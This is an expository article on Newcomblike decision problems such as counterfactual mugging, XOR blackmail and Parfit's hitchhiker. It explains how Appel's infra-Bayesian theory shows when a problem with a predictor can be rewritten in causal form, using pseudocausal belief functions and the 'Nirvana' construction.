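# When a decision problem with predictors can be treated as causal: the fairness condition on counterfactual effects

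## Decision problems in which the world responds to what you would do

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose when the outcome depends partly on the choice and partly on the state of the world. In most of its problems, the world responds only to what the agent does. If a driver takes the motorway, for example, how she would have handled the country road makes no difference to her journey. In a smaller family of problems, a predictor works out what the agent would do in some situation and acts on the answer, which may prevent that situation from ever arising. Philosophers call these problems Newcomblike, after Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. The question is when an agent can treat a problem that depends on what it would do in other situations as if only its actual actions mattered.

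An agent can learn an ordinary causal problem by trying things and watching what follows, and most methods of planning and learning rely on this. It has no comparable record of how the world responds to things it never did. The usual methods would still work on a problem with a predictor if it could be rewritten as an ordinary causal problem in which every plan kept nearly the same value. Alex Appel, who writes as Diffractor, proved a theorem about when this is possible in infra-Bayesianism, a decision theory in which an agent judges each plan by the worst case over a set of probability distributions. Some well-known problems can be rewritten this way and others cannot, and the difference is visible in how the problems are constructed.

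### Five problems

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem (Slate, *Thinking Inside the Boxes*, 2002), and Nozick (1969) introduced it to philosophers in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice*. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000, while box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor put the million in B if and only if she expected the agent to take only B, and she has since left. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, set her accuracy at 99%.

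Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 work, differs from Newcomb's problem in that the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor's rule therefore has to specify what the agent sees. She puts the million in B if and only if she predicts that the agent would leave A behind on seeing both boxes full. An agent who finds B full can take both boxes for $1,001,000 or B alone for $1,000,000, and one who finds B empty can take both for $1,000 or B alone for nothing. An agent inclined to take both boxes will usually find B empty, and so will seldom see both boxes full, which is the case the predictor considered.

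Vladimir Nesov posed the next problem in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Omega, the stock name in this literature for a reliable and honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100, and the agent's answer has no other consequences. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. Omega can work out what the agent would have done even though it never asks for the money when the coin lands heads.

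*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) introduced XOR blackmail under the name Evidential Blackmail, with a story about a stock-trading program, a possible scandal at a company and a demand for $100 million. In the version now current, a homeowner hears a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter if and only if exactly one of the statements "there are termites" and "she would pay" is true, a condition logicians call "exclusive or", or XOR. The letter explains all this and asks for the money. Yudkowsky objects to the name in the LessWrong wiki's *Termite dilemma*, since this is not what people ordinarily mean by blackmail. The predictor did not put the termites there, and paying the predictor will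 not remove them.

Parfit's hitchhiker goes back to *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit 1984). An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take the agent to the city if she believes the agent will then go to a cash machine and give her $1,000. She cannot enforce the bargain once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert counts as a loss of $1,000,000. These figures come from Yudkowsky and Soares. In the version quoted in the LessWrong wiki's *Parfit's Hitchhiker*, the driver is an expert at reading facial expressions and wants only $100.

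Yudkowsky and Soares hold that the hitchhiker and transparent Newcomb are the same problem, and the payoffs support this. If the agent in transparent Newcomb takes both boxes whenever B is empty, as it sensibly would, then subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff gives $0 for taking both full boxes, −$1,000 for leaving A behind, and −$1,000,000 for finding B empty. These are the hitchhiker's payoffs for cheating the driver, paying her, and dying, respectively.

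### What three decision theories recommend

A follower of causal decision theory compares acts by their effects. She imagines changing her act and whatever it brings about, while holding the rest of the world fixed. In Judea Pearl's notation, she picks the act *a* with the highest expected utility E[U | x, do(a)], where *x* is what she has observed and do(a) means setting the act to *a* from outside without changing its causes. In Newcomb's problem, she reasons that B is full with some probability *p* that her choice cannot alter. Taking B alone is worth *p* × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × 1,000,000 + 1,000, which is more for any *p*, so she takes both. She also holds the predictor's past behaviour fixed in the other four problems, so she takes both full boxes, refuses to pay Omega, ignores the letter and does not pay the driver.

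Evidential decision theory, which goes back to Richard Jeffrey, ranks acts by how good the news of performing them would be. The agent maximises the conditional expectation E[U | x, a]. Taking only box B is strong evidence that B is full, so the expected value of doing so is 0.99 × 1,000,000 = $990,000, against 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = $11,000 for taking both boxes. The agent therefore takes B alone, unless it was already certain of taking both, in which case the conditional expectation for taking B alone would be undefined.

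Evidential reasoning loses this advantage once the agent observes the relevant facts. When the agent can see that B is full, leaving A behind gives no further evidence about B, and the choice is between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000. Similarly, the hitchhiker already in the city knows that she has survived, and the agent facing Omega knows that the coin landed tails, so both keep their money. In XOR blackmail, however, the evidential reasoner pays. Given that the letter has arrived, paying implies no termites and a loss of $1,000, while refusing implies termites and a loss of $1,000,000. Soares and Fallenstein point out that this inference from the evidence is sound but useless for deciding what to do, because paying has no effect on the infestation. A predictor who knows that an agent reasons this way can collect from it whenever the house has no termites.

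The remaining approach is to choose a *policy*, a rule that specifies the agent's action after every possible sequence of past actions and observations. An updateless agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility, as judged before it observes anything, and then takes the action that policy specifies for its situation. Soares and Fallenstein credit the name and the main formulation to Wei Dai in 2009, with David Gauthier's 1994 work as a forerunner. Yudkowsky and Soares analyse four of the problems here, all except counterfactual mugging, and their functional decision theory gives the same verdicts on those four as the updateless approach.

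An agent that chooses its policy early also needs a view of what the predictor would have done had the policy been different, which Soares and Fallenstein treat as a separate idea. Someone who chose among policies but held the prediction fixed, because the predictor had already made it, would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Updateless agents treat the prediction as varying with the policy. Soares and Fallenstein could offer no fully satisfactory general account of how to work out such dependencies. The descriptions of the five problems specify them by stating what the predictor does for each policy.

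*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up to Nesov's post, gives the updateless value of a policy of paying in counterfactual mugging as half the utility of losing $100 plus half the utility of gaining $10,000. If utility is measured in dollars, this policy is worth $4,950 and the policy of refusing is worth nothing. In XOR blackmail, let *p* be the chance of termites. A refuser loses *p* × $1,000,000 on average. A payer loses the same amount, plus another $1,000 whenever the house is sound. With Soares and Fallenstein's original figures (a 0.4% chance of scandal, a $150 million loss from a scandal and a $100 million demand), the average loss is $0.6 million for an agent who refuses and $100.2 million for one who pays.

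The table gives all the verdicts. Its values assume a predictor that is 99% accurate in the two box problems and the hitchhiker, and perfect in the other two.

| Problem, and what the agent has seen | Causal | Evidential | Updateless | Expected dollars, by policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb (nothing) | take both | take B | take B | take B: 990,000; take both: 11,000 |
| Transparent Newcomb (B is full) | take both | take both | take B | take B: 990,010; take both: 11,000 |
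| Counterfactual mugging (tails) | refuse | refuse | pay | pay: 4,950; refuse: 0 |
| XOR blackmail (the letter) | refuse | pay | refuse | refusing saves 1,000 × (1 − *p*) |
| Parfit's hitchhiker (the city) | refuse | refuse | pay | pay: −10,990; refuse: −990,000 |

Evidential and updateless reasoners agree on Newcomb's problem, the only one of the five in which the agent sees nothing relevant before choosing. They disagree on the other four because only evidential reasoners take what they have observed as given when they choose. Causal and updateless reasoners agree only on XOR blackmail. In that problem, the prediction affects nothing but whether a letter arrives, and the letter does not harm someone who will not pay.

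Causal decision theorists would sign a binding promise to take only B if someone offered it before the predictor made up her mind, because the promise would then cause her to fill the box. Similarly, according to the LessWrong wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued that an agent who meets Omega repeatedly should pay, since paying now improves its chances of getting the $10,000 in the next round, and causal decision theory seems to recommend the same.

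### Depending on an act and depending on a policy

In an ordinary causal problem, the chance of each new observation depends only on what the agent has done and seen so far. So if two policies prescribe the same acts at every step of a course of events, that course of events must be equally likely under both, however much the policies differ in other situations. If the likelihoods differ, the world is responding to the policy as a whole, including the parts of it that the agent never carries out.

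Transparent Newcomb fails this test. Suppose two agents would both take both boxes on finding B empty, but on finding B full, one would take only B and the other would take both. The events "B is empty; the agent takes both boxes and leaves with $1,000" have a probability of 1% for the first agent and 99% for the second, even though both would act the same way on finding B empty. The difference comes from what each would do on finding B full, a situation that is unvisited in these events.

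In the hitchhiker problem, the unvisited situation is the city, where the agent would decide whether to pay. An agent that dies in the desert never makes that decision, but its probability of dying there is 1% if it would pay and 99% if it would not. In counterfactual mugging, the unvisited situation is the request for $100, which Omega makes only on tails. Omega pays the $10,000 only on heads, without making the request, and the agent's chance of receiving it is one half if it would have paid the $100 and zero if it would not.

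In XOR blackmail, the unvisited situation is holding the letter. An owner who would pay receives the letter exactly when the house has no termites, and an owner who would refuse receives it exactly when the house is infested. The chance of termites is *p* for both owners, and only the letter's arrival depends on what they would do. When no letter comes, its absence depends on how the owner would have answered it.

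Newcomb's original problem differs from the others because every agent faces the boxes and makes the choice the predictor tried to predict, so no situation goes unvisited. A policy specifies only one act, so knowing the act is enough to know the policy. No course of events is open both to an agent who takes only B and to one who takes both boxes, so there is nothing for the test to compare. The predictor acts before the agent, which is enough to divide causal from evidential reasoners, but she responds to something the agent then actually does.

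These differences matter when we put the problems into causal form. A causal description has to treat the prediction as a fact about the world that the agent's choice does not affect. It therefore allows worlds in which the prediction is wrong, and an agent that plans for the worst case has to consider those worlds unless its own actions can rule them out. The agent can rule them out only by reaching a situation in which it acts differently from the prediction. In Newcomb's problem it always reaches such a situation, but a traveller who the driver wrongly predicts won't pay stays in the desert, where she has no opportunity to show that she would have paid.

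Appel's theorem requires that the effect of a wrong prediction on the course of events be at most a constant times the agent's chance of proving it wrong. Both the effect and the chance are discounted for delay, so changes and exposures far in the future count for less. The usual summary, that the effect must be "proportional" to that chance, is stricter than the theorem requires. The condition is only an upper bound, so a wrong prediction that the agent is certain to expose meets it even if the error changes nothing.

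## How a decision problem is written as a belief function

To measure the effect of a wrong prediction, we need to know what would happen to the agent under each policy it might have had. Infra-Bayesianism represents this information with a *belief function*, which takes a policy and returns the agent's uncertainty about what would happen if it followed that policy. Appel developed the theory with the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, starting with a series of posts in 2020. Most of the definitions below come from a revision Appel published in April 2021.

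### Histories, policies and belief functions

The agent alternates forever between choosing an action from a finite set A and receiving an observation from a finite set O, so a *history* is an infinite sequence a₀o₀a₁o₁a₂o₂… A problem that stops after a few steps fits this pattern if blank actions and observations fill the rest of the sequence, and a problem that starts with an observation fits if a blank action is put first. The examples below omit the blanks.

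A policy π is a function from finite histories to actions. A history is consistent with π if every action in it is the one π prescribes at that point. Policies here are deterministic, but an action can be "toss this coin and do what it shows", with the result of the toss as part of the next observation. This leaves open whether the coin is fair and whether something in the agent's surroundings can interfere with it.

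A belief function Θ assigns to each policy π a set Θ(π) of probability distributions over the histories consistent with π. In counterfactual mugging the agent makes only one choice, when Omega asks for $100 after tails, so there are two policies:

Θ(pay) = { ½ (tails, pays $100) + ½ (heads, gets $10,000) }

Θ(refuse) = { ½ (tails, keeps $100) + ½ (heads, gets nothing) }

Each set has a single member, because the coin is fair and Omega is always right. Θ specifies how the sets differ on heads, but not how Omega reaches its prediction. Belief functions therefore give a definite way to write down what would follow from a different policy once someone has worked it out, but they do not supply the general method for working it out that Soares and Fallenstein lacked.

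Appel also requires that changes to what a policy does in the remote future make little difference now. Suppose an agent faces Newcomb's problem over and over. The definition allows a predictor who fills box B whenever she expects the agent to take only B in each of the next hundred rounds. It excludes a predictor who fills the box only if she expects the agent to take only B forever, because a single predicted lapse in round one billion would leave the box empty today. In the 2020 version, Appel used this requirement to prove that a best policy exists. The 2021 version has a weaker requirement, which still excludes the second predictor.

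### Worst cases over sets of distributions

One distribution per policy is enough for counterfactual mugging, but Θ(π) may contain many. Kosoy explained why on the podcast AXRP, using the example of a world that is an infinite string of bits. Suppose an agent believes that every even-numbered bit is 0 and has no idea what governs the odd-numbered ones. Any single probability distribution over the string, including a weighted average of other distributions, also assigns probabilities to the odd bits. If the process behind the odd bits is too complex for the agent to compute, every distribution it can work with may be wrong about them. The set of all distributions that make the even bits 0 with certainty expresses the agent's belief without assuming anything about the odd bits.

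Economists call this kind of uncertainty Knightian, after Frank Knight. Sets of distributions were used under the name *imprecise probability* before Kosoy applied them to learning agents. She regards problems with predictors as a special case. An agent that could fully predict its own predictor could do the opposite of what the predictor expected, so the agent's models cannot fully describe a world with predictors. The five standard problems need sets only when we recast them in causal form, where the prediction may be wrong, because each policy determines the probabilities when we state the problems in full.

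A set of distributions gives a range of expected utilities, and infra-Bayesianism takes the lowest. For a utility function U with values between 0 and 1, the worst-case value of a policy is

Θ(π)(U) = min { E_μ[U] : μ ∈ Θ(π) },

where E_μ[U] is the expected utility under the distribution μ. The agent picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Suppose, for example, that Omega's coin might be biased, and the agent knows only that the chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6. In dollars, the worst case for paying is 0.4 × 10,000 − 0.6 × 100 = $3,940, and refusing is worth nothing at any bias, so the agent pays. (Rescaling dollars to the range from 0 to 1 does not affect the comparison.) If the true distribution belongs to the set, the agent's expected utility is at least the worst-case value, so the value serves as a guarantee.

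A belief function is *crisp* if all its values are sets of probability distributions. The theory normally takes these sets to be closed and convex, meaning they contain their limit points and all weighted averages of their members. This does not change the worst-case values. The expected utility of a weighted average of two distributions is the same weighted average of their expected utilities, so it cannot be below the lower of the two.

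Crisp sets lack a consistent way to update when the agent learns something. Suppose the agent in counterfactual mugging sees tails, discards the histories with heads and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. It then refuses to pay, as an evidential reasoner would, even though the policy it chose beforehand was to pay. Kosoy gives this problem as the reason for moving to more general objects. These are built from pairs (*m*, *b*), where *m* is a measure, which assigns histories weights that need not add up to 1, and *b* is an amount of guaranteed utility. The value of a pair is *m*(U) + *b*, where *m*(U) is the sum of the utilities weighted by *m*. An *inframeasure* is a set of such pairs, and its value is again the lowest value among its members.

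With these pairs, the agent can discard a history but keep its value. When the coin lands tails, the paying policy still has a weight of ½ on losing $100, which contributes −$50, and the discarded half contributes a guaranteed ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. The total is $4,950, the same as before the toss, and refusing is still worth $0, so the agent pays. This result depends on the value the agent assigns to discarded histories. Here it used their actual utility, but the translation into causal form uses a different value.

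### Three kinds of hidden state

A belief function treats the policy as an external input. The same problem can also be described using a single hidden state that is fixed from the start and includes everything, even the agent. Appel sorts belief functions into three classes according to what this state must contain.

For an *acausal* belief function, the state is a policy together with a history consistent with it. The agent starts out completely uncertain about which policy it has, and for each policy π its uncertainty about the history is Θ(π). We recover Θ(π) by updating on the statement "the policy is π" and looking only at the history. Since the policy is part of the state, anything in the world may depend on it. Every belief function can be written this way, so "acausal" imposes no restriction, and ordinary causal problems count as acausal too.

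For a *pseudocausal* belief function, the state is only a history. We now update on the statement "this is a history that π could produce", so a policy matters only by ruling out some histories. In counterfactual mugging, the possible distributions over states include the two above. An agent that would pay cannot produce the history "tails, keeps $100", so the distribution meant for an agent that refuses gives a one-half chance of a contradiction. Appel's rule for updating counts a contradiction as the best possible outcome, so this mismatched distribution does not determine the worst case.

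In transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, the state must include the agent's policy. An agent that takes only B when B is full and both boxes when B is empty could produce either of two histories, "B is full; takes B" or "B is empty; takes both". If the state includes the policy, only the first history is possible for this agent. If the state is just the history, the second can't be ruled out, because nothing in it shows that it belongs to a different agent, one that would have taken both boxes had B been full. The first agent's worst case then falls from $1,000,000 to $1,000, and it no longer has a reason to leave A behind.

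For a *causal* belief function, the state is a deterministic environment, a function from the history so far and the agent's latest action to the next observation. An environment specifies a response to anything the agent might do, but it does not take the agent's policy as an input. A policy π and an environment *e* together produce a single history, written π·e. A probability distribution over environments represents chance, and a set of such distributions represents Knightian uncertainty.

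Appel proved in 2021 that each of these state spaces captures exactly its own class. We can turn any belief function in the class into uncertainty over the states and recover it unchanged. Conversely, uncertainty over the states always produces a belief function in the class, up to a possible rescaling of utilities. Every causal belief function is also pseudocausal.

### The definition of a causal belief function

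It is often hard to see whether some set of environments lies behind a given belief function, so Appel's definition constructs the only candidate that could work and then tests it. For crisp belief functions the construction is as follows. Let ζ be a probability distribution over deterministic environments, and let π·ζ be the distribution over histories that results when π meets an environment drawn from ζ. Collect every ζ that is acceptable for all policies at once:

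E = { ζ : π·ζ ∈ Θ(π) for every policy π }.

Then Θ is causal if, for every policy π,

Θ(π) = { π·ζ : ζ ∈ E }.

The set on the right cannot contain anything outside Θ(π), because E admits only distributions that pass that check. A belief function passes the test if the set also contains everything in Θ(π), meaning that every distribution the belief function allows for one policy comes from some ζ that it allows for all of them. For general inframeasures, Appel likewise works back from each Θ(π) to the environments that could have produced it, keeps what all the policies have in common, and runs each policy on the result.

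As an example, suppose a lamp comes on or stays off, and the agent then presses left or right. A policy states which button the agent presses in each case, so there are four policies. Suppose also that the lamp comes on half the time, whatever the policy. Then

Θ(π) = { ½ (on, π(on)) + ½ (off, π(off)) },

where π(on) is the button that π prescribes when the lamp is on. Let ζ give a weight of ½ to the environment in which the lamp comes on and ½ to the one in which it stays off. This single ζ reproduces Θ(π) for all four policies, so the belief function is causal.

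Now suppose that the lamp comes on if and only if the agent would press left on seeing it lit. For policies that press left when the lamp is on, Θ(π) contains only the history (on, left). For all other policies, it contains only (off, π(off)). If the agent always presses left, ζ must light the lamp with probability 1, and if the agent always presses right, ζ must light it with probability 0. No ζ can do both, because the lamp is set before the agent presses a button. E is therefore empty, and the belief function is not causal. This problem is transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor, apart from the money.

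Counterfactual mugging fails for the same reason, because the payment when the coin lands heads depends on the agent's policy, but the agent takes no action in that case. A pseudocausal problem is therefore not necessarily causal, and the translation has to add something to it.

We could make the lamp problem causal by letting the lamp come on with any probability under every policy, so that the set of environments includes every response the lamp might make. But an agent that would press left on seeing the lamp lit would then have to plan for the lamp staying off, as if the agent had a different policy. If the agent wants the lamp on, its worst case would be equally bad under all four policies, because this version removes the dependence on policy that made the problem interesting.

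Different distributions over environments can also give the same causal belief function. Suppose the lamp now responds after the agent presses a button, and comes on half the time whichever button it is. An equal mixture of "always on" and "always off" fits this description, and so does an equal mixture of "on after left only" and "on after right only". Pressing the other button would have had the same result in the first mixture and the opposite result in the second. No experiment could distinguish the two mixtures, because the agent presses only one button. The set E in the definition contains both, because it is the largest set of distributions that gives the right belief function.

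### How the definitions changed

The 2020 version also assigned a set to every *partial* policy, meaning one that leaves some situations undecided, and it imposed nine conditions before introducing the three classes. A theorem in the same work showed that the sets for complete policies determine all the others. The 2021 version therefore keeps only complete policies, and it needs five conditions.

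The treatment of contradictions also changed. In 2020 they had infinite reward, which had to be kept apart from ordinary utility at every step. In 2021 Appel worked out how to give them a value of 1 on a scale from 0 to 1, so that they could enter calculations like any other outcome. This also affects which problems count as pseudocausal. Under the 2020 definition, which depends only on which histories are possible, a distribution allowed for π must also be allowed for π′ if π′ could produce every history in it. When contradictions have a finite value, the probability of reaching one also matters, and the definition becomes more demanding.

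In *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, Diffractor and Vanessa now advise newcomers to start with Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* instead of the 2020 posts, because the notation in those posts is obsolete. Newer work calls belief functions "laws" and tends to have the agent minimise a loss instead of maximising a utility. The worst case is then a maximum, and the prefix changes from "infra" to "supra". *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* follows this convention, and its results carry over to utilities with the signs reversed.

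### Planning one step at a time

A belief function covers whole policies. With two actions and two observations, an agent that acts five times must choose an action for each of 31 possible situations, which gives 2³¹, or about 2.1 billion, policies. Comparing them one by one soon becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Planning and learning algorithms avoid this comparison by using a model that works one step at a time.

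The standard model of this kind is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states and gives, for each state and action, a probability distribution over the next state. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives observations and has to infer the state from them. An *infra-POMDP* replaces each distribution with a set of distributions or a more general inframeasure. It consists of uncertainty about the initial state and a rule that takes a state and an action and returns the uncertainty about the next observation and the next state. To turn it into a belief function, we let a policy choose the actions, apply the rule repeatedly, and keep only the actions and observations.

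Appel proved that an infra-POMDP always gives a causal belief function if its transitions are crisp and satisfy some technical conditions. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* proves, conversely, that every crisp causal belief function comes from a crisp model of this kind. A crisp belief function is therefore causal exactly when it has such a model. In the construction used for the converse, each state consists of an environment and the history so far. The agent begins completely uncertain about which of the compatible environments it is in, and the environment then generates observations with ordinary probabilities.

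Planning is simplest when the agent can observe the state. *Crisp Supra-Decision Processes* has an example about a population of Sumatran tigers, which conservationists can protect from poachers for a year or leave alone. With protection, the chance of extinction within the year is 0.06. Without it, the chance depends on how well connected the groups of tigers are, which is hard to measure, so the model allows any value from 0.08 to 0.20. Suppose that extinction carries a loss of 1 and each year of protection a loss of 0.1.

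The calculation works backward from the last year. In that year, protecting the tigers has an expected loss of 0.1 + 0.06 = 0.16, and leaving them alone has an expected loss of 0.20 in the worst case, so the conservationists protect them. For the year before, they count a further loss of 0.16 if there are still tigers when the last year begins. The expected loss over the two years is then 0.1 + 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.16 ≈ 0.310 with protection and 0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.16 = 0.328 without it, so they protect the tigers in that year too. Planners who assumed the most favourable figure would leave the tigers alone in the last year, because they would expect a loss of only 0.08.

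At each step, this procedure uses only the current state, the available actions and the worst distribution in one set, without evaluating a whole policy. It is efficient whenever that worst distribution is easy to find, for example when each set consists of the weighted averages of a finite list of distributions. Appel and Kosoy also proved that, with finitely many states and actions and a constant discount factor, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, not on the time or earlier events.

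We can also read such a model as a game in which the agent picks an action and an opponent then picks the worst distribution that the model allows, so results about learning to play such games apply to infra-Bayesian agents. Researchers outside infra-Bayesianism also study closely related models, such as the *robust POMDPs* that Suilen (2026) presented in a seminar for the Society for Imprecise Probabilities. In a robust POMDP, the transition probabilities are known only to lie within certain sets, and the agent plans for the worst case.

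Hidden states matter more here than in ordinary probability theory, where we can always replace the hidden state with the record of past actions and observations. Appel reported in 2021, as a preliminary finding, that this seems to fail for sets of distributions. For example, suppose a coin has a fixed but unknown chance of heads between 0.4 and 0.6. A model with a hidden state can set the bias once, at the start. A model that uses only past tosses has to allow the whole range after every toss. It therefore also allows a coin that has a 0.4 chance of heads after each head and 0.6 after each tail, which no coin of fixed bias can match.

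Infra-POMDPs with non-crisp transitions can represent some problems with predictors directly. Appel proved that, under similar technical conditions and after rescaling, any such model gives a pseudocausal belief function. *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* uses non-crisp transitions to model repeated versions of Newcomb's problem, XOR blackmail and counterfactual mugging. But the planning procedure in the tiger example and the interpretation as a game both rely on crisp transitions. To use either on a problem with a predictor, we have to replace the contradictions between policy and history with an ordinary state that the agent can enter.

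## The two-step translation into causal form

The first step of Appel's translation drops the assumption that the world responds to the agent's true policy. The predictor may be wrong about the agent, but the agent receives the highest possible utility if it ever acts differently from the prediction. The second step turns this reward into a state that the agent can enter, so that an environment can respond to the agent's actions without access to its policy. The first step can lower a policy's value, but the second does not change any values.

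### Updating on the agent's own policy

A *misprediction* occurs when the world responds to policy π while the agent in fact follows another policy, π′. Let μ be one of the distributions in Θ(π). As long as the two policies prescribe the same actions, events unfold with the probabilities in μ. Where they first differ, the agent does something that has no chance of happening under μ, so μ gives no information about what would come next. Appel treats this clash between prediction and action as a contradiction and assigns it a utility of 1, the top of the scale. The expected utility of the misprediction is then

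E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′).

Here h ∼ π′ means that the history h is consistent with π′, and h ≁ π′ means that it is not. The factor 1(h ∼ π′) is 1 for consistent histories and 0 for inconsistent ones, so consistent histories keep their ordinary utility. The total probability of inconsistent histories, μ(h ≁ π′), counts as guaranteed utility. This is the *chance of exposure*, the probability under the misprediction that the agent reaches a situation where it acts differently than predicted.

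In counterfactual mugging, for example, if Omega wrongly predicts that an agent would refuse to pay, the chance of exposure is ½. The misprediction is therefore worth at least ½ to the agent, however little it values getting nothing on heads.

Contradictions are rewarded because the agent evaluates its policy by the worst case. Ordinary conditioning discards whatever is inconsistent with the evidence, but doing that here would amount to giving contradictions a utility of 0. Suppose a set contains two distributions. One gives a probability of 0.2 to histories consistent with the agent's policy, the other gives them 0.8, and in both cases those histories have an average utility of 0.5. If contradictions count as 0, the expected utilities are 0.1 and 0.4, so the agent evaluates its policy by the distribution under which it would rarely follow that policy. If contradictions count as 1, the expected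 utilities are 0.9 and 0.6, and the worst case comes from the distribution that fits the policy better.

Ordinary conditioning also rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Appel leaves this step out because the translation has to combine the results of many updates, and rescaling would multiply each result by a different factor, so they would no longer be comparable.

An agent that observes something about the world needs a different rule, under which the histories it discards keep their actual utility, as in counterfactual mugging after tails. Appel, commenting as Diffractor, makes the same point about Parfit's hitchhiker in reply to a reader who had given the desert histories the top utility once the agent was safely in the city. Let dying have a utility of 0, surviving and paying 0.4, and surviving without paying 0.5, and let the driver predict correctly 99% of the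 time. When the agent reaches the city, it discards the histories in which it died, but these keep their actual utility of 0. Paying then has an expected utility of 0.99 × 0.4 = 0.396 and not paying has 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005, so the agent pays.

The two rules differ because the agent's policy could have produced some of the discarded histories but not others. An agent in the city could have died in the desert while following its current policy, and a good policy takes that possibility into account. A history that the policy could never produce belongs to some other agent, so the utility of that history doesn't affect how good the policy is.

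### Letting the predictor err

In the original problem, an agent with policy π′ faces only the distributions in Θ(π′). The translated belief function, Θ_p, lets the world respond to any policy at all. For an agent that follows π′, we take every policy π in turn, update each distribution in Θ(π) on consistency with π′, and pool the results. The worst-case value of π′ becomes

Θ_p(π′)(U) = min { E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′) : π any policy, μ ∈ Θ(π) }.

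The agent knows what it will do but doesn't know which policy the world is responding to. We can reach the same result through the hidden states of the previous section. An acausal belief function needs states that contain both a policy and a history. If we delete the policy from every state and keep the history, we get Θ_p. The only remaining link between the prediction and the agent's real policy is the utility of 1 for contradicting the prediction.

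Θ_p never assigns a policy π′ a higher value than the original Θ does. The new value is a minimum over the policies to which the world might respond, and these include π′ itself. Every history in Θ(π′) is already consistent with π′, so updating changes nothing in that case, and the correct prediction contributes exactly the original value, Θ(π′)(U). If the value of a policy falls, some misprediction must be worse for the agent than the correct prediction.

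Replacing some utilities by 1 can only raise an expected value, so no misprediction is worth less than the original value of the policy that the world responds to. The value of a good policy can therefore fall to that of the worst policy in the problem, but no lower, and the worst policy's value stays the same.

In the lamp problem from the previous section, the translation reduces a good policy's value to the minimum. The lamp comes on if and only if the agent would press left on seeing it lit. Suppose a lit lamp is worth 0.9 and a dark one 0.1, whichever button the agent presses. Always pressing left is worth 0.9 in the original problem. Now suppose the agent still always presses left, but the world responds to a different policy, which presses right when the lamp is lit and left when it is dark. The lamp stays dark and the agent presses left, as predicted. No contradiction arises, so the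 misprediction is worth 0.1, and so is the policy of always pressing left. The other three policies are also worth 0.1 after the translation.

If the agent wants the lamp off, the translation does no harm. Suppose a dark lamp is worth 0.9, a lit one is worth 0.1, and the agent would press right on seeing the lamp lit. Its original value is 0.9. The only bad misprediction is one that lights the lamp, but then the agent sees the lit lamp, presses right and contradicts the prediction, which counts as 1. In general, when a policy is supposed to prevent a bad situation, a wrong prediction puts the agent in a position to refute it. A perfect predictor causes trouble when the policy is supposed to bring about a good situation, because a wrong prediction then keeps the agent out of the situation in which it could refute the error.

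For some belief functions the first step is harmless whatever the agent wants. This is so if, for all policies π and π′, every μ in Θ(π) and every utility function U with values from 0 to 1,

E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′) ≥ Θ(π′)(U).

This inequality is Appel's 2021 definition of a pseudocausal belief function. The left side is what the agent gets if the world responds to π by mistake, and the right side is the worst the agent can get if the world responds to the agent's real policy. Appel describes the condition as reality having no incentive to mispredict the agent. If an opponent chose the worst case, it would gain nothing by getting the agent's policy wrong.

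The lamp problem fails the inequality because the definition covers all utility functions, including that of an agent who wants the lamp on. An agent who wants it off still loses nothing. Pseudocausality is therefore a property of how the world responds to policies. Even if a problem lacks this property, the translation may still work for an agent with certain preferences.

The translated belief function Θ_p satisfies the inequality for every starting problem. Suppose the agent follows π′ while the world responds to π under the rules of Θ_p. The agent then gets a utility of 1 on every history inconsistent with at least one of π and π′. This is at least as good as getting 1 only on histories inconsistent with π′, which is how Θ_p evaluates π′. So only the first application of the step can change any values.

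### Turning contradictions into a state

After the first step, a contradiction is still only a quantity of guaranteed utility with no event attached to it. An ordinary environment has to return an observation after every action. Appel therefore adds a new observation and a new state, both called *Nirvana*, for when the agent acts against the prediction.

The resulting model is an infra-POMDP whose state is a complete history. If the agent takes the next action in the history, it receives the observation that follows, and the model moves on to the next step. If the agent takes any other action, it enters Nirvana and stays there whatever it does. Histories that contain Nirvana have utility 1, and all others keep their utility under U. Appel's full version also allows the agent to enter Nirvana at any moment, even if its actions have matched the history. Since this can only help the agent, it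 never affects the worst case.

This response depends only on the agent's latest action and the stored history. These are enough to detect a departure from the prediction, whatever the agent would have done elsewhere. Each transition is also crisp because it leads to a set of ordinary probability distributions, so the model gives a causal belief function. In the original form of the pseudocausal model, a wrong action led to a contradiction, which is not a probability distribution.

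Appel proved that this step preserves every value. If Θ is pseudocausal and Θ_c is its causal version, then

Θ_c(π′)(U_N) = Θ(π′)(U)

for every policy π′ and every utility function U from 0 to 1, where U_N is the utility function extended to give Nirvana a value of 1. To see why, follow a single stored history h. If π′ could produce h, the agent can go through the whole of it without a contradiction, and the worst that can happen is U(h). If π′ could not produce h, the agent departs from it at some point, enters Nirvana and gets 1. Averaging over the distribution μ from which h comes gives

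E_μ[U(h) · 1(h ∼ π′)] + μ(h ≁ π′),

the same expression as before. The worst case over all π and μ is therefore the value that the first step assigns to π′, and for a pseudocausal belief function that is the original value.

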